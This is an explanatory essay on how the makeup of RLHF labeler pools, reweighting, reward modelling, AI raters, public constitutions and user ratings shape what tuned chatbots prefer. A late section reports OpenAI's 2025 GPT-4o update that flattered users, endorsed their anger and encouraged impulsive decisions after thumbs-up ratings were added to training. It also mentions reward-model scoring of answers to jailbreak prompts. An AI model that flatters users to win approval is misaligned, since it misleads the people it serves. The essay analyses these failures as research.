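OpenAI had one labeler rank the outputs for most InstructGPT prompts. With three labelers per prompt, the same budget would have covered 11,000 prompts instead of 33,000, but OpenAI would have learned where its labelers disagreed, and one person's odd taste would have had less influence on any single prompt. A cheaper option is to have nine extra people judge only 1,000 of the prompts. This would add 9,000 rankings, or 27%, and would show which kinds of prompt labelers disagree on.

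The benefit of extra votes depends on how the developer uses them, because taking a majority vote before training exaggerates the majority's lead. If 70% of labelers prefer output A to output B, a majority of three randomly chosen labelers will prefer A 78% of the time. A reward model trained on many such majority verdicts will score A 1.29 higher than B, compared with 0.85 higher if it learns from each vote separately.

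A majority verdict suits questions of policy or fact, but when a developer is measuring opinion, it hides how opinion is divided. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* treats majority rule as the usual starting point when labelers have the authority to decide. People who lose a vote can accept the result more easily if they have a chance of winning other votes. A religious minority that loses every vote about religion has no such chance on the subject it cares about most.

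Some statistical methods also estimate how reliable each labeler is. Xu and Jurgens trace them to 1979 work by Dawid and Skene, who assumed that every item has one true answer and estimated the answers and each person's error rate together. This approach works well for checking whether a summary has a wrong date. But on questions of taste, it can rate people as unreliable because they hold a minority view. If two Catholics kept objecting to jokes that the other 38 labelers found harmless, it would discount their judgments.

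Extra labelers from the same pool also can't supply a view that nobody in the pool holds.

### Weighting the judgments of an unbalanced pool

Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 30 of 40 labelers are under 35, but 40% of users are. Each younger labeler gets a weight of 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, and each older one gets 0.60/0.25, or 2.4. The ten older labelers then have 60% of the influence, the same as older people's share of users.

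The price is a less precise estimate, because so much depends on ten people. The effective number of labelers is

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The weights add up to 40 and their squares to about 66, so the effective sample size is 1,600/66, or about 24. On a question where each person's view is fixed, the margin of error grows from 15.5 points to about 20.

Weighting is worthwhile only if the groups differ enough to justify this loss. Suppose 70% of younger users and 40% of older users like emojis, so 52% of all users do. The unweighted pool will overstate that figure by 10.5 points on average. Weighting removes this bias and reduces the typical error from about 13 points to 10. But if the two groups differ by only 10 points, the bias is 3.5 points, and weighting increases the typical error from about 9 points to 10. In this example, weighting reduces the typical error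 only when the groups differ by more than about 18 points.

When preferences vary from prompt to prompt, weighting starts to help at a smaller gap between groups, because chance differences between labelers matter less. If lasting differences between people account for 5% of the variation and each labeler judges 830 prompts, weighting helps once the groups differ by about 4 points. In the study of social dilemmas by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the largest gap between age groups was 6 points. Weighting by age would help a little with preferences like those if they vary from prompt to prompt, but would do harm if each person's view were fixed.

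Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the pool. If no labeler is over 65, the formula for that group's weight divides by zero, and reweighting the other labelers' judgments won't reveal what people over 65 prefer. A group with only one labeler is almost as hard to correct for. If 10% of users are over 65 but only one of the 40 labelers is, her weight is 4 and her judgments stand in for those of a tenth of the users. If she hates bulleted lists, the weighted data will suggest that all older users do.

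Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested weighting on 3,000 tweets with simulated labelers. In their imagined population, half of the people were quick to call a tweet offensive and half were slow to. The unbalanced dataset had six labels per tweet from the slow type and three from the quick type. The researchers duplicated the quick type's labels, which is equivalent to doubling their weight, and trained a classifier on the result.

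Trained with the copies, the classifier estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as accurately as one trained on balanced data. Without them, its estimates got worse as the two types grew further apart. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying gave no overall improvement, although it seemed to help on the tweets that divided people most evenly.

Eckman and colleagues also found that the imbalance barely changed the classifiers' F1 scores on offensive language. F1 depends only on whether the classifier's yes-or-no answers are right, so predicting 90% when the true share is 60% gives the same score as predicting 60%. The difference matters for a reward model, because the gap between two scores depends on the share, and tuning can magnify that gap. A developer that checks only how often its reward model picks the right winner could miss the effect of an unbalanced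 pool.

The simulation was also a favorable case for weighting, because the researchers weighted by the one trait that made their labelers differ. A real developer may know its labelers' ages but not how easily they take offense. Eckman and colleagues say that weights reduce bias only if the characteristics they use are related to the judgments. The developer also needs reliable figures on its users, and labelers sometimes give false information about themselves.

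### A representative pool doesn't ensure a representative model

Even if every group has exactly the right influence on the preference data, the tuned model may give nearly everyone the majority's favorite answer. If 70% of labelers prefer A to B, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At its optimum, tuning then multiplies the starting model's odds of producing A rather than B by e^(0.85/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table assumes that the starting model produced A and B equally often.

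| Labelers who prefer A | Reward gap | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Share of A at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 69% | 98% |
| 48% | −0.08 | 48% | 31% | 2% |

At β = 0.02, the setting OpenAI used for InstructGPT, raising the share of the pool that prefers A from 48% to 52% takes the model from almost never producing A to almost always producing it. The composition of the pool therefore matters most when users are almost evenly split. Suppose 60% of users under 35 and 42% of older users prefer A. If 40% of users are under 35, then 49.2% of all users prefer A, and a model tuned on their judgments at β = 0.1 would produce A about 42% of the time. If 75% of the pool is under 35, then 55.5% of the pool prefers A, and the model would produce A 90% of the time.

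Weighting would correct that on average, but the weighted pool of 40 has a margin of error of 20 points on such a question, so chance could easily put either answer ahead.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best strategy is always to give the highest-scoring output, however small its lead. Researchers call this preference collapse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty, designed to make the model's outputs match the labelers' preferences. If 70% of labelers prefer A to B, the model would give A 70% of the time and B 30%. The usual penalty achieves this match only if its weight, β, is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give A or B. If the starting model gave B four times as often as A, tuning at β = 1 would produce A only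 37% of the time.

Matching the labelers' split between answers isn't always better for users. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. If the model always gives A, 70% of users get the answer they prefer. If it gives A at random 70% of the time and B otherwise, the share falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, because many users get the answer that others prefer. Matching makes more sense when variety is useful, as with story ideas, or when a model that always took the majority's side could influence public opinion. The 2024 paper recommends matching only where there is no single correct answer.

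### What comparisons leave out

A comparison also doesn't show how much the choice matters to the person making it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families. The reward model learns to score that information low, and students who need the grant may never hear about it.

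Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each lose one point of benefit by reading a paragraph that is irrelevant to them, while the other 20% each gain 20 points from it. The average benefit of including the paragraph is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 points. But even if the pool matches the users perfectly, 80% of the comparisons would favor leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call a labeler's income "hidden context" because it affects her judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A developer could ask labelers how strongly they feel, but people use rating scales differently and could exaggerate to get their way.

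They also prove that, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of outputs, ordinary reward modeling combines people's preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. The rule ranks each output by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose 55% of labelers rank three outputs A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But A wins only 55% of its comparisons, while B wins 72.5% because everybody prefers it to C. The reward model will therefore score B highest.

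That is arguably a good result, since B is the only output that nobody ranks last. But it depends on C being included, so the developer's choice of outputs can change which one wins. A's supporters could also make A win by pretending to like B least. Labelers paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but organized volunteers might.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or followed conflicting instructions. The method needs no extra labels and no information about the labelers.

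They tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model wasn't told which instructions the labelers had followed. When it learned from only one kind of judgment, the text explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When it learned from both, the text explained only 53%, so the method had detected that information was missing from the model's inputs.

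The researchers then used the reward models to score answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful response. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom of its predicted range, the best version made this mistake for 13%. It was 66% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement depended on using the bottom of the range, because versions that used the average did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model, at 31% and 32%.

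The experiment used two sets of instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about groups of people with different values. A range of scores also doesn't show who disagrees. Scoring outputs by the bottom of the range gives a few strong objectors close to a veto.

### Predicting what each labeler would say

If a developer knows who made each judgment, it can model the labelers separately and decide later how to combine them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this for toxic comments in *Jury Learning*. In their dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from 0 to 4 and gave their age, race, politics and other characteristics.

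The user of the system specifies a jury, such as 12 seats, half for women and a third for Black labelers. For each new comment, the system draws labelers at random to fill those seats, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result, along with how often the juries disagreed. The user can change the composition without collecting new labels.

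The predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have produced by default, and using them changed 14% of the decisions. A jury's composition therefore affects the results, but the 14% isn't evidence that the new decisions were better.

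Jury learning requires personal information about every labeler and enough judgments from each one. In the jury learning dataset, every labeler had rated at least 20 comments. Twenty is too few to train a separate component for each labeler, but Xu and Jurgens explain that methods that give each labeler a position in a shared space can handle thousands of labelers, because the model can learn from people with similar habits. InstructGPT, by contrast, had hundreds of rankings per person but too few people to fill a varied jury.

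The interface does not let the user fill seats from a group with too few members in the dataset, and prompts the user to collect more data. This is better than giving those few members a large weight, which hides the shortage. But the jurors' votes are still predictions, and a real juror might vote differently than predicted or change her mind after hearing from the others. Somebody also has to decide the makeup of the jury. Gordon and colleagues think the developer should do this openly, and they suggest involving the community the system will serve.

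### Do demographic weights stereotype people?

Counting an older labeler's judgments 2.4 times can look like treating her as a spokesperson for older people. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from their group's average.

Weighting doesn't have to treat the members of a group as if they all agreed. If four of ten older labelers like emojis and six don't, the weighted data keeps that split. The developer assumes only that these ten people, taken together, resemble older users better than the younger labelers do. The objection to weighting is much stronger when a group has only one or two members, because the developer then has no evidence of how much the group disagrees.

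Gordon and colleagues address the objection by modeling individuals instead of groups, so two Black women on a jury can vote differently. Their interface also shows how each juror compares with the rest of her group. The method reduces stereotyping but doesn't eliminate it, because group membership still influences the predictions, particularly for people who supplied few labels.

The danger is greater when a system uses a person's group to decide which answer to give them. Given the 60–40 split over spiritual answers about grief, a chatbot that guessed people's preferences from their religion would be wrong about 40% of them. Weighting the labelers' judgments doesn't require guessing what any individual user prefers.

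### Training rules that protect groups

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small group's judgments have little effect. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead minimize the loss of whichever group the model fits worst. During training, their method gives more weight to groups with high accumulated losses.

Suppose 80% of labelers belong to a group that prefers A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers B just as often. Ordinary training predicts that A will win 74% of the time, which gives a loss of 0.41 for the large group and 1.24 for the small one. Minimizing the larger of the two losses gives a prediction of 50%, with a loss of 0.69 for both groups. The prediction would still be 50% if the small group made up only 0.1% of labelers. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their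 rule can be too conservative and can reduce average performance, and they offer a version that balances the worst group's loss against average performance.

Their method can avoid this compromise by adding the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. The rule then mainly helps groups whose preferences are harder to learn or that have supplied less data. But a model that relies on a group's name to choose its answer can stereotype the person asking.

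Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They compared it with IPO, a method related to DPO that discourages extreme confidence. Over five training runs, the new method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. But the training data used each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so minority views within a country had no influence. The method also protects only groups that a developer has defined and recorded. The researchers say it offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

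*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for group labels. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed number for how sharply people distinguish better outputs from worse ones. MixDPO replaces that number with a distribution, which it learns along with the model. This is meant to stop common but weak preferences from outweighing rare but strong ones. The researchers tested log-normal and gamma distributions on two small models. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which GPT-4-Turbo preferred the tuned model's answer to the one the same model gave before preference tuning.

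| Preference data and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic's data, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic's data, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

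Imai and colleagues emphasize the gamma version's 11.2-point gain with Pythia on PRISM, but that version gained only 2.9 points with Llama and lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's data. The log-normal version never did worse than DPO, but most of its gains were small. With 425 test prompts, only its 8.5-point gain on PRISM was statistically significant. On Community Alignment, every version of Pythia scored below 50%, so preference tuning made its answers worse in GPT-4-Turbo's judgment.

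The win rates also don't show whether the labelers' groups would be happier, because GPT-4-Turbo judged the outputs. Imai and colleagues checked this separately on PRISM, using the labelers' own choices. They measured how much more probable the tuned model made each person's preferred output than the rejected one. This margin was larger with MixDPO across age, gender, education and employment. But the average margin can grow because the gap widens on pairs the model already ordered correctly, so a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model satisfies more people.

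Some of the improvement may also come from a better average. MixDPO could learn the average as well as the spread, while DPO's number stayed fixed at 0.1. Comparing MixDPO with DPO at several other settings would show how much the spread contributes.

MixDPO adds little training time, about 2% with the log-normal version and 10% with the gamma version. But it models only how strongly people prefer one output, and assumes that they share an underlying idea of quality. If half the labelers want a religious answer and half want a secular one, MixDPO still learns a single ranking of the two.

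### Giving different people different answers

When people want opposite things, a developer can let the model adapt to each user. In the example with A and B, always giving A satisfies 70% of users. Asking each user which kind of answer she prefers could satisfy nearly all of them, without guessing her preference from her age or religion.

A model has to learn to follow such requests in both directions. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 4,652 dilemmas between conflicting values, such as taking a risk or playing safe. After being trained to imitate only one side of each conflict, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the right option 85% of the time for users on that side but only 35% for users on the other.

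The researchers then trained models on both sides of each dilemma at once, with a description of the user's preference in the prompt. The small Qwen model now chose correctly 88% of the time for one side and 82% for the other. It averaged 85.1%, compared with 79.8% for the best alternative method trained on the same paired data. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the gain over DPO was much smaller, from 87.0% to 88.9%. Most of that model's improvement came from including both sides in the data, which any of the methods could do.

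The model was given the user's preferences in these tests, so they measure how well it follows a stated preference, not how well it discovers one. The paper's abstract also reports a 44.76% improvement in matching individual users from a limited history. But the same number appears in the results as the small Qwen model's accuracy on questions with several correct options, so the claim needs checking.

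Personalization requires information about each user, either from questions she has to answer or from records of her past conversations, which she may not want a company to keep. A new user still gets the default behavior, which depends on the pool of workers. Personalization also does nothing for other people whom the answer affects. An employer who prefers harsh summaries of application letters would get them, although the applicants had no say.

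## Do AI raters, written principles or user ratings remove the need for a representative pool?

To avoid relying on a paid pool, a developer can have a language model make the comparisons, ask the public to help write the rules that model applies, or collect ratings from users as they chat. In each case, somebody's preferences still shape the trained model, but they enter the process at a different point.

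### A model as the rater

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares outputs using a list of principles written by Anthropic, called a constitution. The model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and assigns a probability to each answer. If it gives 80% to A and 20% to B, the reward model learns from the pair as if 80 of 100 labelers had chosen A. But the 80% is one model's confidence, so it doesn't measure what share of any population would agree.

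The people who write the principles now make some of the judgments that the pool used to make, deciding that respect matters and that, say, brevity doesn't. The principle doesn't define respect, so the rating model's interpretation depends on the text and human judgments that its developer trained it on. Readers disagree, for example, about whether it is more respectful to correct a grieving person's mistake gently or to leave it alone, and the model's training determines which it prefers. Ryan and colleagues found that three chat models tuned on GPT-4's comparisons moved toward American opinion, although no new labelers had taken part.

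OpenAI ran into the same problem when it used a model to rank answers according to its published rules, the Model Spec. One sentence in the Spec says that models should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI concedes that this sentence allows many interpretations, so different ranking models could produce different rankings. It also concedes that its ranker's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the rules.

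Paid labelers may also remain in the process. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained two models for harmlessness with different constitutions, but used the same human feedback on helpfulness for both.

Replacing 40 labelers with one model also loses some of the averaging between people, because labelers' individual quirks partly cancel out, while a model's quirk can affect every comparison it makes. Suppose the model were one person drawn at random from the users, and lasting differences between people accounted for 5% of the variation in judgments. A million of its comparisons would then be no more informative about users' average preference than one comparison from each of 20 randomly drawn users. A real model may be closer to the average than most individuals because it is trained on many people's judgments, though those people weren't a random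 sample either. Adding a second or third rating model may not help much if all of them lean the same way, as the 21 models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* did.

AI raters are most useful for applying a policy that the developer has already chosen, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls extension, and much less useful for finding out what people want. For applying a policy, they have the advantages that they don't get tired, cost very little, and spare people from reading thousands of abusive messages.

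### Can a model imitate the missing groups?

A developer with no labelers over 65 could tell a model to answer as a 70-year-old would. If this worked, the same method could fill every gap in the pool for a few dollars.

In a 2025 paper, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs*, Sun, Pei and colleagues compared nine models' ratings of how polite or offensive texts were with people's ratings. Without instructions about identity, most of the models' ratings were closer to those of White participants than to those of Black or Asian participants. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not consistently bring its ratings closer to that group's, and sometimes moved them further away.

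In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained models on five tasks to predict individuals' ratings from their demographic profiles. Training improved the predictions, which seems to be largely because the models learned the habits of particular labelers. The models learned little about how age, gender or education related to the ratings, as one would expect if most disagreement lies within groups. A detailed profile of an imaginary person may therefore add little information.

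Even a simulation that found each group's favorite answer could exaggerate how strongly the group prefers it. Suppose older users split 60–40 between two answers, and simulated older users choose the majority's favorite 95% of the time. The real votes would give a reward gap of 0.41 between the answers, while the simulated votes would give a gap of 2.94.

A developer can only discover such errors by comparing the simulation with the choices of real people from the group. This might take fewer people than a whole dataset would, but the developer would still have to find them. If the sample left out less educated or less talkative older people, the comparison would not reveal that the simulation left them out too.

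### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to involve more people in writing the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's short summary of the project, says they did so because a small number of AI developers primarily set their models' values and the public has little opportunity to weigh in.

Huang and colleagues used a survey company to recruit 1,002 adults in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools didn't track. They also excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. The other 42% had not,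 so the filter could have removed a large group with its own views about unfamiliar technology.

Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. They judged rules such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and saw no examples of a model's answers. Everyone had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

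The researchers then turned the votes into a constitution in several steps, and made choices at each one.

- They removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything.
- Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by how widely both groups accepted it.
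- They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95.
- They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The score, called group-aware consensus, is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. The cutoff was about 0.72. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74 and is included. One supported by 95% of the first group and 75% of the second scores 0.71 and is excluded, even if the first group is four times as large and 91% of all participants agree with it. The second group can therefore block a rule that would pass by simple majority.

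This protects only groups that are large and distinct enough for the software to detect. If a religious minority makes up 5% of each opinion group and rejects a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.90.

Chance also affected which statements passed the cutoff. Each of the 275 statements received about 140 votes on average, or 70 per group if the groups were equal in size. If 85% of each group truly supported a statement, its measured score could easily fall between 0.62 and 0.82. Half of the statements scored above 0.70, so many were near the cutoff. A different 1,002 people would probably have produced a somewhat different constitution.

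Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed with one another, but selecting for consensus left out many of the statements on which they didn't. The finished constitution therefore doesn't cover many disputed questions, and the rating model has to settle them. The model also has to settle conflicts between principles, such as being friendly and being blunt about a serious mistake, because the researchers did not rank or weight the principles.

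### How the public's rules changed the model

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution, and kept the rest of the training the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

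| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, calculated from paid raters' choices between the models. A difference of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, so they found the two nearly alike. But the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

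On the political survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, the public model's answers matched Americans' opinions slightly less closely than the other model's did, by two to three points for every political group. Both models remained closest to liberals. Huang and colleagues think the gap arose because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its rules about impartiality. If so, the model moved away from Americans' opinions partly because it followed their wishes about how a chatbot should behave. How closely a model matches people's survey answers is therefore a poor test of whether it serves them.

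The experiment shows that changing who writes the principles can change a model's behavior, but the researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully the model followed them. The experiment also gave the participants no lasting control, because Anthropic decided which principle to take from this work for its commercial models. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to those models' constitution.

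### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February of that year.

These participants judged answers instead of abstract rules. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking and rated a set of criteria for a good answer. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of the model applying the Spec and reports that the two agreed about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

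OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but one researcher couldn't read responses from a million people that closely.

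The proposals then went through internal review, where staff also considered safety policy and products already in development. OpenAI never asked participants whether the final wording expressed what they had meant. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the results, describes one adopted change and two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
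|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the politician, party or campaign | adopted | clarifies the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | not adopted | risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | deferred | needs more research and safeguards |

OpenAI had a fair reason to refuse the second proposal. Participants ranked answers to one prompt at a time, and a person who sees nothing wrong with one tailored leaflet may object to ten million of them. But participants only supplied evidence about public opinion, and OpenAI made the final decision, even on the kind of subject where participants and the Spec differed most. The survey directly affected the specification, and any change in a model's behavior depended on how OpenAI later trained it.

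### What the follow-up found

OpenAI went back to many of the same people. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria that participants had written and rated into scoring guides for 986 prompts. A model's answer earns points for each criterion it meets. An average of about 17 people contributed to each prompt. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error for a single prompt would be about 24 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

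The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asks the model to leave out religious commentary and another asks it to include the Islamic context. The short version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria and includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the sample.

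The full version has the opposite weakness. It multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants did not see the criteria that others added, so each added criterion has only its author's rating. A criterion that one person added and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average.

To test the guides, the researchers had 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Both groups preferred the answer with the higher score under the guides in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. This is modest but useful evidence that the criteria also apply to people who had no part in writing them. The scores matched the participants' average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs, because averaging removes individual differences.

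The full version and the short one, which omits the conflicting criteria, did equally well, at 75% and 76%. This test counts only how often the score matches the crowd's average, so ignoring a small minority barely lowers a guide's result. A developer choosing between the versions on this test alone would have no reason to keep the minority's criteria.

OpenAI is still pursuing public input. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

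### Ratings from real users

Thumbs-up ratings seem to remove the need for a representative pool, because they come from users themselves. Users also write prompts in their own languages about their own concerns, and they know what they meant, which labelers often have to guess.

Most users rarely press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do are self-selected. Suppose a flattering answer and a candid answer to a business plan each please 60% of the users who receive them. The flattering answer delights the users it pleases, so 3% of them press thumbs-up, while only 1% of the displeased users press thumbs-down. Users pleased by the candid answer are less excited, and the displeased ones are annoyed, so 1% of the pleased users press thumbs-up and 3% of the displeased users press thumbs-down. The flattering answer would get 82% positive ratings and the candid one 33%, although equal shares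 of users liked them. Collecting ratings from a hundred million users would make these percentages more precise but would not correct the false difference.

Public leaderboards have similar problems. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. These visitors are volunteers who enjoy comparing chatbots or have a professional interest in them. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized its entry to suit human preferences. The votes may accurately reflect visitors' tastes, but a high rank earned this way is weak evidence about what other users need.

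Even a perfectly representative sample of users can reward the wrong behavior if they judge answers too soon. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also wrote that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

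OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining the ratings with other changes in the update, such as newer data and a change to how the model used its memory of past conversations, even though each change had looked beneficial separately. It did not estimate how much each had contributed. Paid judgments don't solve the problem either, since Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models can pick up sycophancy from the large, noisy datasets that developers train them on.

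In OpenAI's testing before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. A user may press thumbs-up when the model calls her plan to quit her job brilliant, then regret the advice six months later, and a rating collected at the time, from her or anyone else, can't record that regret.

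### Which errors each substitute removes, moves and adds

| Substitute | Error it reduces | Where the choice of people still matters | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raters | carelessness and inconsistent use of the rules | who wrote the principles and whose judgments trained the rater | one misreading can affect every comparison |
| Public input into principles | dependence on the staff's own values | who takes part, and who selects and words the principles | disputed questions drop out or go to the model |
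| User ratings | wrong guesses about what users meant | who chooses to rate | rewards for flattery and first impressions |

AI raters, written principles and user ratings don't remove the need to ask a well-chosen sample of people, but written principles can make asking them much cheaper. Anthropic's 1,002 participants cast about 38,000 votes on proposed rules, not many more than the 33,000 rankings that InstructGPT's 40 or so labelers produced. Voting on a one-sentence rule takes seconds, while a labeler may need minutes to rank up to nine long answers. The developer can then have an AI rater apply the resulting rules to any number of prompts.

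The saving comes with a loss of detail. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should be respectful, so the vote reveals little about whether people find the joke in which a priest repeats a secret from confession respectful. OpenAI's participants ranked actual answers and could show what they considered disrespectful, but about 17 people per prompt are too few to represent Catholics or any other small group.

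Public input can also represent people who are affected by a model's output but don't use the model. When an employer uses a model to summarize a job applicant's letter, the applicant can't rate the summary, and an AI rater's judgments reflect her interests only if somebody has written a principle about them. A developer can invite her to help write the principles even if she has never used a chatbot, provided that it doesn't screen out people who are unfamiliar with AI.
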